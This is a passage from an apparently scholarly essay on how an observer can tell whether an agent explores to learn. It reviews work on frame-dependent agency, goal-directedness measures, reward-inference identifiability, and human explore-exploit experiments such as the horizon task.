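*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* makes the most general case for this. It takes four conditions for agency from earlier philosophical work: the system must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to what it encounters. The paper argues that each condition depends on a prior commitment.

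Goals are the central case. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of keeping it at that temperature, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. We need a further principle to dismiss such goals as meaningless, and different principles rule out different goals. Similarly, formal methods for finding the source of an action give different answers depending on which causal variables someone includes in the model, although it seems obvious that a bird flaps its own wings and that a wall does not knock itself down.

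The condition about adapting matters most for exploration, since learning is of little use if it doesn't change behaviour. The UCB robot pulls A or B depending on its record, so its choices change with experience. But the rule that maps records to choices never changes, so someone could say that the robot has done the same thing all along. The paper argues that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we decide to count.

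Much of this seems to depend on a definition rather than a frame, since people who disagree about whether a fixed rule can be adaptive may agree about everything the robot does and would do. The paper also moves quickly from claiming that somebody has to choose a frame to claiming that the choice is arbitrary. It later suggests, following Dennett, that we might select frames by their predictive power. If that works, the choice is no more arbitrary than the choice between Jones's description and Brown's.

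The paper presents its argument as purely philosophical and leaves a proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work. Without that definition, nobody can say how to convert a description from one frame to another or what would stay the same. The argument does show that "Is this system trying to learn?" is an incomplete question until someone specifies the system and what counts as trying, but the completed question may still have an objective answer.

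### Can anyone measure a goal?

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They criticise, among others, a definition by MacDermott and colleagues, under which behaviour is directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the agent pursues that goal optimally. A mouse that heads straight for the cheese in a maze scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low.

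Rajcic and Søgaard look for cases where this goes wrong. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good, so random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. They also replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Whether the mouse then counts as seeking the black hole depends, they argue, on how the modeller sets up the problem. (They grant that MacDermott and colleagues may already have an answer to a similar case about a stone that cannot move.)

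The empty maze is a good example for studying exploration, but I do not think it shows what it is meant to show, because every path is equally good only for a mouse that knows there is no cheese.

A mouse that thinks there may be food in a maze has a reason to look in each square once and not go back. In a three-by-three maze, it could start in a corner and search all nine squares in eight steps. A mouse that chose every step at random would do this about once in 260 tries. So an observer can distinguish searching from wandering even in an empty maze, if she ascribes beliefs to the mouse as well as a goal. A measure that ignores the mouse's uncertainty will specifically miss exploration.

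Their point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or relief from hunger. Aims of learning have the same problem. The player who pulls B may want to know how often it pays, whether it pays more often than A, or only whether it will pay this time. Experiments could distinguish some of these aims, but an observer can always describe an aim in more detail than the behaviour so far can establish.

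Some researchers hope to avoid such problems by looking for goals inside the system. Rajcic and Søgaard tested this approach by training up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then training another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they concede that the kind of program they used may explain the result. They also examined only raw weights, whereas Xu and Rivera, whose work they criticise, examined the activity inside a network. A goal that nobody can read from the weights might still be detectable in how the network processes its inputs.

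Rajcic and Søgaard say that a measure of goal-directedness reveals only the relation between a system and the framework someone uses to model it. Dennett could agree with that and still reject their conclusion. How well a framework predicts a system is a relation between the two, but two people who apply the same framework to the same record will get the same result. Rajcic and Søgaard do not object to using such measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions, so the remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as "objective".

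### Where the random-number generator sits

The argument from frames does not apply to random exploration, which needs no aim, but random exploration may depend on a frame in another way. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* reports an example from the computer scientist Nan Jiang, in which a learning program uses a neural network and a pseudo-random number generator. We can draw the boundary of the agent around the whole program, or around only the last few layers of the network, leaving the generator outside.

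If the random number generator is part of an epsilon-greedy player, she sometimes chooses at random and pulls B even though A has the higher estimate. If the generator and the step it controls are outside her, she is a purely greedy agent who always chooses A, but an unreliable lever occasionally gives her B instead. The random step is then noise in her environment, and she explores no more than the player whose hand slipped.

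Both descriptions give the same pulls, the same payoffs and the same growth in the evidence behind the estimates. They also give the same result if an engineer switches the generator off. If we know where the boundary between the agent and its surroundings lies in each description, we can translate one into the other without losing anything, much as we can convert velocities between reference frames. The choice of description changes only whether we credit the exploration to the agent or to its surroundings.

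Some boundaries are also more useful than others. To get the same behaviour from the player on a new pair of machines, an engineer would have to move the generator with her, which is a reason to count it as part of her. Randomness caused by a worn lever on the old machine would stay with that machine.

The generator's output is also random only to observers who lack its program and starting point. Dennett notes that a computer's random numbers come from a short program, so anyone who had both could reproduce the whole series. Such an observer could predict every turn on which the player tries B.

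### The probability that something is an agent

Two groups of researchers have turned parts of Dennett's idea into mathematics. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate how probable it is that a system is an agent, given only its behaviour. They compare two kinds of description and leave out the design stance. A *device* follows a rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* pursues a goal. They give the two kinds equal probability at the start, work out how probable each makes the observed behaviour, and apply Bayes' rule:

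P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

They tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Described as a device, the triangle reacts to its last move and to whatever is in front of it. That gives 24 situations with four possible moves in each, which allows roughly 10¹⁴ deterministic rules. Described as an agent, it wants to reach one of the balloons. At each step it makes one of the best moves towards that balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Because ε is unknown, they average over all its possible values.

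| What the triangle did | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon that was 36 away | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The triangle that wasted 30 steps still counts as an agent because its balloon was hard to reach, and few reactive rules would have got it there. But the calculation treats its departures from the shortest path as random errors. Orseau and colleagues call ε an "exploration parameter", and also introduce it to represent agents that are only approximately rational. A deliberate detour to look down a corridor would have raised ε just as a blunder would.

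In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned round and went to a different one. The device description did better than an agent description with a single fixed goal. When Orseau and colleagues allowed the agent to change its goal, the agent description did much better. They did not include the possibility that the triangle had gone to look at the first balloon before deciding.

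This is a limit of the experiments more than of the method. The general theory allows the agent to be uncertain about its environment and learn about it, so a step taken to see round a corner could be one of the best moves. In the experiments, however, the agent has a complete map and nothing to find out. If our robot had a complete map, it would know that B never gives a reward, and all seven of its pulls of B would be errors. If the calculation allowed for uncertainty, the early pulls could count as good moves. The returns to B on turns 8, 18 and 43 would still be errors, because an ideal planner that had left B would not go back.

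### Beliefs and goals in one package

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, include uncertainty from the start. They imagine a theorist who knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs and asks which beliefs and goals she could consistently ascribe to it. She ascribes both at once as a *teleo-environment*, which consists of an imagined environment that the system supposedly believes it is in and a signal that marks success. The system need not be able to see the signal. The ascription is permissible if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once in that environment.

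This framework can describe information-seeking. The agent in the earlier example started between two possible goals and walked away from both to find out which was right. The theorist can ascribe to it the belief that one of the two squares brings success, the other ends the game, and a sign at the bottom of the grid shows which is which. Given those beliefs, the best plan is to walk down first, which serves only to get information. As the agent moves, the theorist can update the ascribed beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided she also assumes at each step that the agent has not yet succeeded.

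But the framework permits too many interpretations. McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least one permissible interpretation, which may be trivial. A theorist can interpret any deterministic system as believing that it will lose all hope of success unless it does exactly what it does. Under that interpretation, the agent in the grid walks down because it believes it must, and it reads the sign as an order. The agent therefore explores under one permissible interpretation but not under the other, and McGregor and colleagues say that their framework does not yet provide a way to determine which is better.

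Random exploration fits less well. McGregor and colleagues show that only deterministic behaviour can be the unique best way to reach a goal. If a coin toss between two plans gives the best chance of success, each plan must give the same chance by itself. The theorist can still say that an epsilon-greedy program aims to learn. Because it is certain to pull B a hundred times sooner or later, its behaviour is optimal for the goal of collecting a hundred results from B. But any program that keeps returning to B is also optimal for that goal, so the goal does not explain why this one chooses at random.

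This changes when the system has a limited memory. Suppose the player wins a prize if she tries both machines in two pulls, but cannot remember on the second pull what she did on the first. If she always makes the same choice, she pulls one machine twice and loses, whereas tossing a coin each time lets her win half the time, which is the best she can do. McGregor and colleagues discuss a similar puzzle about an absent-minded driver, and find that the theorist cannot ascribe beliefs to him that update in the usual way. Variable choice can therefore be the best way to cover the options for an agent that has no consistent set of beliefs about what it has already tried.

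McGregor and colleagues suspect that limits like these may also help decide which interpretations are better. Dennett's test may offer another way. The interpretation in which every move is compulsory must specify each move, so it is about as long as a full list of the behaviour and would grow with the grid. The interpretation "It goes to read the sign, then heads for the square the sign indicates" would stay the same length in a grid of any size.

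## What choices can and cannot tell an observer about motive

The player has two pulls left, has never tried B, and pulls it. An observer who sees this, and knows that A pays with probability 0.52, can explain the pull in at least five ways:

- The *randomiser* expects more from A and usually plays it, but on one turn in five she picks a machine at random, and this time she got B.
- The *information-seeker* starts with B because the best plan for two pulls does, with an expected total of 1.093 against 1.04.
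- The *false believer* is certain that B pays with probability 0.6, though it really pays with probability 0.4.
- The *novelty-lover* expects only 0.50 from B, but she enjoys playing an untried machine, and the enjoyment is worth another 0.05 to her.
- The *misrememberer* once won on some other machine and remembers the win as B's, so her estimate for B is 0.67.

Only the information-seeker pulls B for what it will teach her.

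The observer learns little from her last pull. If B pays, all five would play it again, except when the randomiser occasionally chooses at random. If B fails, the information-seeker, the novelty-lover and the misrememberer move to A, as the randomiser usually does, while the false believer stays with B.

### A bonus or a hopeful start

The novelty-lover is moved by what she wants, and the false believer by a mistaken expectation. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that a difference of this kind never shows in the behaviour of some learning programs. It compares a program that receives a bonus on top of its ordinary reward with one that gets no bonus but starts with higher estimates of future reward.

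The bonus has to take a particular form. The designer gives every situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and when the program moves from *s* to *s*′ it receives

bonus = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where γ is the weight the program puts on a reward one step later. If γ is 1, the program gives back on leaving a situation whatever it gained on entering.

Suppose A and B are in separate rooms off a corridor. A program enters one room and pulls the lever once, and the game ends. Room B has a potential of 0.4, everywhere else has a potential of 0, and γ is 1. All estimates start at 0, and the program moves each one a tenth of the way towards any new evidence. It enters room B, and the machine fails. The program receives 0.4 for entering the room, so its estimate for entering rises to 0.04. It loses 0.4 when the game ends, so its estimate for pulling the lever falls to −0.04.

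The other program gets no bonus, but starts with an estimate of 0.4 for pulling B's lever. As with the first program, its estimate for entering the room rises to 0.04, because entering leads to a lever with a high estimate, and its estimate for the lever falls by 0.04, to 0.36. If they choose greedily, both programs will now go back to room B, although B has just failed. An observer could describe one as liking the room and the other as overestimating the machine, but could not tell from their choices which is which.

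Wiewiora's proof requires both programs to have the same experiences and learning rate, and to store a separate estimate for every action in every situation. Under these conditions, the programs' choices also match if each program's choices depend only on the differences between its own estimates, as they do in greedy and epsilon-greedy programs. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) calls the conditions for this equivalence unrealistically strict.

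The result also does not apply directly to two machines in the same room. The potential depends only on the room, so it raises the estimates for both machines equally and cannot explain a preference for B. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan, in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials that also depend on the action. For example, one program could start its estimate for B at 0.9. Another could start it at 0.5, add 0.4 to it whenever it makes a choice, and subtract 0.4 from each of B's payoffs when it learns. The two programs would always make the same choices.

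Most ordinary likings do not have this form. A player who likes B's colour might get an extra 0.05 from every pull and never give it back. If B paid half the time, it would be worth 0.55 to her and she would always prefer it to A, whereas a player who was only too hopeful about B would eventually learn to prefer A. An observer with a long record can therefore distinguish some desires from some beliefs. But *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that even when designers set the potentials to the correct values, a program's ability to use the bonus depends entirely on its starting estimates. An observer therefore has to assume something about those estimates to infer the bonus from behaviour.

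### Any aim fits, given the right mistakes

Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward an agent is pursuing from its behaviour. Most methods assume that the agent pursues this reward well, apart from random slips. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They divide an agent into a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into a policy and so includes all of the agent's biases. They also assume that the observer knows the agent's complete policy and everything about its environment, which is more than any real observer could know.

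Every reward is compatible with every policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces the policy anyway. The information-seeker's choices therefore fit a desire for money, a desire to wear out the levers, or no desire at all.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. That seemed to help against the interpretation in which every move is compulsory, because it had to list the moves, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that a bad explanation need not contain such a list. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Take the shortest program that makes the information-seeker's choices. With a few more symbols, it becomes any of these:

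- She wants nothing, and just does what the program prescribes.
- She wants only to do what the program prescribes, and succeeds every time.
- She wants only to disobey the program, and always does whatever serves that aim worst.

Another player wants to *lose* as much money as possible but always picks the worst plan for doing so. She makes the same choice as the information-seeker in every situation, including starting with B when she has two pulls left. Reversing both the reward and the planner turns the information-seeker's program into hers and adds almost nothing to its length.

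These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign are short. In an unreasonable one, any chosen explanation could be written as a single symbol. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation most people would find sensible is considerably more complex than the silly ones. They point out that human biases are detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about what is rational.

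That shows the sensible explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the same behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces the information-seeker's choices over thousands of games may well be one that calculates the best plan for winning money. The explanation that she "wants nothing and follows the program" would then include the sensible explanation and be slightly longer.

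This reply is weaker against the player who wants to lose, because the difference in length is so small that a change of programming language could reverse it. Physicists can ignore two minus signs that cancel out, since both versions of a law make the same predictions, but an observer of motive wants to know which sign the reward has.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions that don't come from observation, and that people already make such assumptions about one another. If we assume that people mostly do things that serve their aims, we can rule out that a player is trying to lose, but not that the player has a false belief or loves novelty, because in both of those cases the player is doing what serves their aims as they see it.

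### When the observer already knows how the player learns

In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) let the observer assume much more. Their observer sees which slot machine a player pulls on each turn, but not what it pays, and tries to estimate how often each machine pays. If the player already knew the best machine, she would always pull it, and the observer couldn't tell how much worse the others were. A player who is still learning takes longer to give up on a machine that is only slightly worse, so her choices give the observer more information.

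One of the rules they study is *successive elimination*. The player pulls every remaining machine in turn, and drops a machine once its average payoff is at least 2*C* below the best average, where

*C* = √(2 ln *T* / *n*)

*T* is the total number of turns, and *n* is the number of times she has pulled each machine so far. She drops a machine as soon as its average falls 2*C* behind the other's, so the observer can use 2*C* as an estimate of the gap between the two payoff probabilities. Suppose the player has to learn about A as well and has 10,000 turns. The observer estimates a gap of 0.43 if she drops B after 400 pulls, and 0.21 if she drops it after 1,600.

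A similar method works for a player who uses the upper confidence bound rule. In both cases, the observer needs to know the rule, its settings and how often the best machine pays. An observer who doesn't know the settings can still learn the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that one machine is twice as far behind the best as another.

Even if an observer knows that a player will do well in the end, the player's choices may not show how much the machines pay. The player could choose at random for the first 100 of 1,000 turns and then stay with whichever machine had the best average. Guo and colleagues point out that the observer could not estimate the payoffs from these choices, because the player's random pulls would be the same whatever the machines paid.

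The paper also proves a lower limit on error that applies to every learning rule and every method of estimation. If a player is expected to pull a machine *n* times, there are cases in which the average error in estimating its payoff is at least 1/(16√*n*). The paper's methods come close to this limit, so an observer can estimate payoffs more accurately when the player explores more. In one test, a program used the upper confidence bound rule to compare 20 ways of charging a battery, with payoffs based partly on real experiments. An observer who saw only the order of the program's choices estimated battery life more accurately as the record grew longer.

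Guo and colleagues infer the payoffs from how the player explores, which is a problem for an observer trying to identify her motive. If she pulled B 1,600 times because she liked its colour, the calculation would still give a gap of 0.21, and the observer could not tell from the result that it was wrong. They also leave players who choose at random, as people sometimes do, for later work. Their method therefore cannot tell our five agents apart.

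### Shortening the horizon and hiding the result

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) states that if two rewards lead to the same policy under the observer's model of the agent, the observer cannot distinguish them by observing that policy. But the observer can change the situation so that different motives lead to different choices.

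In the *horizon test*, the observer offers the same choice with only one pull left. The information-seeker now plays A, because she cannot use anything she would learn about B. The false believer still plays B. The player must know that this is her last pull, and B must be a machine of the same kind that she has never tried. The second pull of the original game cannot serve as this test, because by then she has already seen one of B's results.

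In the *hidden-feedback test*, she has two pulls, but the observer tells her beforehand that she will not see what B pays until the game is over. Her winnings still count. If she starts with B, she learns nothing and should play A next, for an expected total of 0.50 + 0.52 = 1.02. Playing A twice has an expected total of 1.04, so the information-seeker plays A. This test applies the measure of information value from *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs*.

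| Agent | Two pulls left | One pull left | Two pulls left, B's result hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomiser | B on 10% of turns | B on 10% of turns | B on 10% of turns |
| Information-seeker | B | A | A |
| False believer | B | B | B |
| Novelty-lover | B | B | B |
| Misrememberer | B | B | B |

The two tests can give different results for a player who likes finding things out for its own sake. She may pull B on her last turn if she will see the result, but not if the observer hides it. An observer who used only the horizon test would mistake her for the novelty-lover.

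Other changes can distinguish the last three agents in the table. Before a one-pull game, the observer could have the player pull B once without showing her the result. She would learn nothing, but B would no longer be new, so the novelty-lover would switch to A. The observer could also show the player a written record of her past results. The misrememberer would see that she had never won on B and would switch to A. The false believer would stay with B because her certainty never depended on her results.

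This approach has formal support. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) shows that an observer who can freely choose how an agent's actions affect its environment needs only a few experiments to recover the agent's reward as fully as is theoretically possible. This result holds for an agent that pursues its reward well. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that if the agent's rationality is also unknown, more environments may not help, because the player who tries to lose money and fails would fail in all of them.

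*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) comes closer to the horizon test. It studies agents that discount later rewards and whose choices are noisy in a known way. An observer who sees such agents pursue the same reward with two different discount factors can recover the reward up to an added constant. According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), this works in a single environment only if the environment meets a further condition.

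The observer also has to know how far ahead the agents are planning. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) describes a simple problem with two experts whose discount factors are unknown. For every pair of discount factors they assumed, the researchers found a reward that explained both experts' behaviour, but it was not always the true one. About 40 per cent of these rewards did badly on new tasks. Similarly, an information-seeker who expects to pull B again tomorrow may pull it on what the observer thinks is her last turn, and so look like a false believer.

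### How strong is the evidence?

People make mistakes, so one choice in each test cannot settle the matter. Suppose the information-seeker and the false believer each make the choice they prefer with probability 0.95, and the randomiser always chooses B with probability 0.1. The observer sees a player choose B with two pulls left, and A in a separate game with one pull left. If slips in the two games are independent, the probability of seeing both choices is:

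- information-seeker: 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025
- randomiser: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- false believer: 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475

The choices therefore favour the information-seeker over the randomiser by about 10 to 1, and over the false believer by 19 to 1. If the novelty-lover and the misrememberer are equally reliable, the odds against each of them are also 19 to 1.

If the observer initially thought all five agents equally likely, the choice of B with two pulls left would raise the probability of the information-seeker only from 20 to 24 per cent. The choice of A with one pull left would then raise it to 80 per cent. But if false believers were 19 times as common as information-seekers, the two would be equally likely after both choices.

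The figure of 0.95 is generous, because a real player might easily miss the difference in value between the machines. With two pulls left, B is better for the information-seeker by only 0.053, and with one pull left, A is better by only 0.020. If the information-seeker and the false believer made the choices they preferred only 70 per cent of the time, the odds would fall to about 5 to 1 against the randomiser and 2 to 1 against the false believer. An observer would do better to use machines and horizons that make this difference larger.

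Some rival explanations remain plausible after both choices because they also involve responding to the horizon. A *flexible randomiser* might choose B with probability 0.4 when there are two pulls left and 0.1 when there is one. She would make both observed choices with probability 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the odds against her are only 2.5 to 1. They would reach about 100 to 1 if the observer saw the same two choices in five independent pairs of games.

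More pairs would not distinguish the information-seeker from a *variety-seeker*, who likes to play each machine once and save the surer one for last. With one pull left, she takes the surer machine, so her first choice matches the information-seeker's in both games. The hidden-feedback test separates them because she will still start with B when she cannot see its result. She will also leave B after a win, when the information-seeker would stay.

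The tests also don't rule out a player who follows a chart listing which machine to pull in every situation, including one where B's result is hidden. If the chart is correct, she will pass every test that the information-seeker passes. Whether she is exploring then depends on what we think justifies saying that someone is exploring.

### Three standards of justification

The most permissive standard is *best prediction*. An observer may say that an agent acts in order to learn if that description predicts its choices better than any rival description. An observer can apply this standard equally to people, animals and machines, without access to their inner workings. It fits Dennett's idea that the intentional stance is justified by how well it predicts.

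The weakness of best prediction is that the result depends on the situations in which the observer tests a description. Suppose a player's liking for a machine fades as she gets used to it, at about the same rate as she runs out of things to learn. In long games, "she seeks information" might predict her choices as well as any rival description. But with one pull left, she would still choose the unfamiliar machine, even though she could not use what she learned in a later pull. A defender of best prediction can say that the observer should have included short games, but somebody has to realise that short games matter.

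Under the standard of *response*, an observer may ascribe an exploratory motive only if the agent's choices change in the right way when the observer changes what the information is worth and leaves the immediate payoffs alone. This excludes the false believer even if she and the information-seeker have behaved identically in every game so far. It also excludes agents that we might want to include, such as a robot that uses the upper confidence bound rule. The robot ignores the horizon and may return to B on its last turn.

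To apply the response standard, the observer also needs to know what the information is worth to the particular agent. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* discusses a 1994 study of people playing Tetris, a game of fitting falling blocks together. Players sometimes moved a block away from an obvious gap and then back again. A perfect reasoner would learn nothing from this, since everything is already on the screen. The researchers argued that the moves make sense only as a way for players to improve their own information. An observer who calculated the value of information for a perfect reasoner would get zero and overlook this purpose.

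Under the most demanding standard, *internal cause*, an observer may ascribe an exploratory motive only after finding what produced the choice inside the agent and confirming that this cause depends on what there is to learn. This standard can distinguish agents that behave identically, such as Wiewiora's two programs, because an engineer can check whether a program receives a bonus.

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence. In this hand, the two aims are exact opposites. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine two versions of her algorithm. One estimates her chances from the cards and calls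 if she will probably win, and the other estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if she will probably lose. Someone who could read the algorithm would know which aim she had.

The standards disagree in the following cases:

| Agent | Best prediction | Response | Internal cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player whose liking for a machine fades, seen only in long games | Exploratory | Not exploratory | Not exploratory |
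| Player who follows a correct chart | Exploratory | Exploratory | Not exploratory |
| Robot using the upper confidence bound rule | Doubtful, since its rule predicts better | Not exploratory | Exploratory, because of the bonus |

The player with the chart is the hardest case for the response standard. An observer who only wants to predict whether she will try an unfamiliar machine in a longer game can ignore the chart. The chart matters if the observer wants to predict what she will do in a situation it doesn't cover, such as a game with a third machine. She would have no instructions for that game, while the information-seeker could work out a new plan.

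A claim about why an agent made a choice is best judged by what inside the agent caused the choice, but observers often cannot identify that cause, and even those who can look inside must interpret what they find. Armstrong and Mindermann warn that reading Alice's algorithm reveals her aim only if its variables mean what their names suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else, and the parts of a human brain do not come with names.

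## Experiments that try to separate the motives of people and animals

Psychologists cannot determine a person's motives by examining her brain, so most of them use the standard of response and vary how useful information is to her. The best-known experiment of this kind uses two slot machines, much like the player's.

### The horizon task

In *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014) had 31 students each play 320 short games on a pair of on-screen slot machines. Each pull gave between 1 and 100 points. A machine's rewards clustered around an average that stayed fixed during a game, and one machine's average was always 4 to 30 points higher than the other's.

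For the first four pulls, the screen showed the student which machine she had to play. In some games she played each machine twice, and in others she played one once and the other three times. She then had either one free pull or six, and could see from the start which. Wilson and colleagues analysed only the first free pull.

In ordinary bandit experiments, people choose freely and soon play the better-looking machine more often, so the machine they know least about is usually also the one that looks worse. Someone who picks that machine may want to learn about it or may have made a mistake. The forced pulls remove this correlation, but only for the first free choice, because after that the student's own choices affect what she knows.

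Wilson and colleagues described the first free pull with two main numbers. The *information bonus* α is how many points' worth of extra appeal a machine has because the student knows less about it. The *noise* σ is how loosely her choices follow the points. If the less familiar machine looks *d* points better (or worse, if *d* is negative), and she has no preference for left or right, she picks it with probability

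1 / (1 + e^(−(*d* + α)/σ))

The table uses made-up values to show how the two numbers affect her choices differently.

| Student | Picks the less familiar machine when it looks 8 points worse | Picks it when the machines look equal | Picks the machine that looks 8 points worse when she knows both equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little noise, no bonus (σ = 4, α = 0) | 12% | 50% | 12% |
| More noise (σ = 8, α = 0) | 27% | 50% | 27% |
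| Little noise, large bonus (σ = 4, α = 8) | 50% | 88% | 12% |

Noise makes her less sensitive to the points, but it can never make her prefer the machine that looks worse. A bonus can make her prefer that machine, but it has no effect when she has played both machines equally often.

The bonus and the noise both rose when more pulls remained. With six free pulls, the students picked the less familiar machine half the time even when it looked 8 points worse. Of the 30 students in the analysis, 25 had a larger bonus in the long games and 28 had more noise. Wilson and colleagues concluded that people use both directed and random exploration.

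The one-pull games also provide a baseline. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans* explains that comparing the two kinds of game controls for how much each person likes or dislikes ambiguity in general. The novelty-lover and the false believer would each be equally drawn to the unfamiliar machine in both kinds. Such attitudes do seem to affect choices. Members of the same group asked 30 people to choose between two wheels of fortune, one with some of its payoffs covered. People picked the partly covered wheel 38 per cent of the time when they had one spin and 56 per cent when they had five, which suggests that they were wary of it unless they could use what they learned from it.

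The change in the bonus is therefore good evidence that people sometimes choose an option because it is informative, but we can't tell from the record which choices those were. In the table, the bonus raises the student's picks of a worse-looking machine from 12 in a hundred to 50, so she would have made about a quarter of those 50 picks without it.

The change in noise is harder to interpret. An ideal planner would have no noise in either kind of game, and a smaller bonus than the students had. Six pulls are harder to plan for than one, so some of the extra noise could be ordinary error. People may also take less care over a pull when five more will follow it. In both cases their choices would yield useful information, but people would not be varying them for that purpose.

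Other experiments with the task suggest that the two kinds of exploration have different causes. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected only directed exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* found that only directed exploration was related to how people value delayed rewards. This makes sense if people seek information for the sake of later winnings. If the randomness in their choices served the same purpose, we might expect it to be related to impatience too, but the lack of a correlation is only weak evidence that it serves a different purpose or none.

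### How much of the noise is exploration?

Apparent noise in people's choices may come from a regular habit that the researchers left out of their model. For example, if a student gives extra weight to the last payoff she saw but the model uses only average payoffs, some of her choices will seem random even though she would make them again in the same situation.

In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) tested this by secretly giving 65 people each game twice, several minutes apart, with the same forced pulls and payoffs. If a person picks the lower-average machine in 20 per cent of games purely by chance, her two choices should differ in 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32 per cent of pairs. If she makes all of those picks out of a fixed habit, her two choices should never differ.

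People's choices fell between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson fitted a model with both kinds of variability and estimated that at least 14 per cent of the variability in people's choices was a regular response to what was on the screen, so some "random exploration" is not random. The rest may be random, or may depend on something the screen did not show, such as the previous game. Both kinds of variability grew in proportion when more pulls remained.

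Variability can also arise earlier, while a person is learning. Suppose the player should estimate machine B at 0.50, but she has updated her estimate incorrectly to 0.60. She pulls B because she estimates A at only 0.52. An observer who calculated the correct estimates would say that she had passed over the better machine, perhaps to explore, when she had picked the machine she thought was better.

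The error also carries over to later turns. If B fails and she moves her estimate a tenth of the way towards zero, it falls to 0.54, where without the error it would have been 0.45, so she pulls B again. A slip at the moment of choice would not have carried over to the next turn, so a model can be used to tell the two kinds of error apart.

Findling and colleagues (2019) used that difference to ask where non-greedy choices come from. They compared models in which people learn exactly but choose noisily with models in which each step of learning is imprecise, and concluded that learning noise accounts for most non-greedy decisions. They also found that pupil dilation and activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region in the middle of the frontal lobes, each predicted how variable the learning steps were. This gives the models some independent support, because neither measurement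 uses the person's choices.

Most of the choices that a standard analysis would call exploratory were therefore greedy given the estimates people actually held. The old question of which number counts as the value estimate has a factual answer here, at least if the model is right. People who act on a bad estimate resemble the misrememberer, who pulls B because she is wrong about it.

This does not fully explain the horizon task. The payoffs from the forced pulls stayed on the screen, so students had little to remember, and imprecise learning alone would not make noise increase with the number of pulls left. Students might have worked out the averages less carefully in long games, but that would need evidence.

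*Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability to unexpected uncertainty* found that people in one condition chose more variably but learned more precisely than in the other conditions. A single measure of "randomness" would have combined these opposite changes. The finding suggests that some variability in choice is more than a side effect of poor learning, but it doesn't show whether people vary their choices in order to learn.

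### Observing or betting

In the *observe-or-bet task*, a player either watches which of two lights comes on or bets on one without seeing the result. Watching earns nothing, and a correct bet earns a point.

Suppose she knows that one of the lights comes on 70 per cent of the time, but not which. If she has ten turns and bets on every turn, she can expect 5 points. If she watches once and then bets on the light she saw, she will be right 58 per cent of the time and can expect 5.2 points from her nine bets. Watching three times raises her accuracy to 61 per cent but leaves only seven bets, so she can expect 4.3 points. If she has a hundred turns and decides in advance how many to spend watching, the best number is seven, which gives her an expected score of about 60 points.

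An observer can label these turns without a model, because watching yields only information and betting yields only a chance of reward. But the experimenter built this division into the task, so the labels don't show that the player has two motives. If she tossed a coin to decide whether to watch or bet, the record would show her exploring half the time. It would also count her watching as exploration if she watched only because she hated losing bets.

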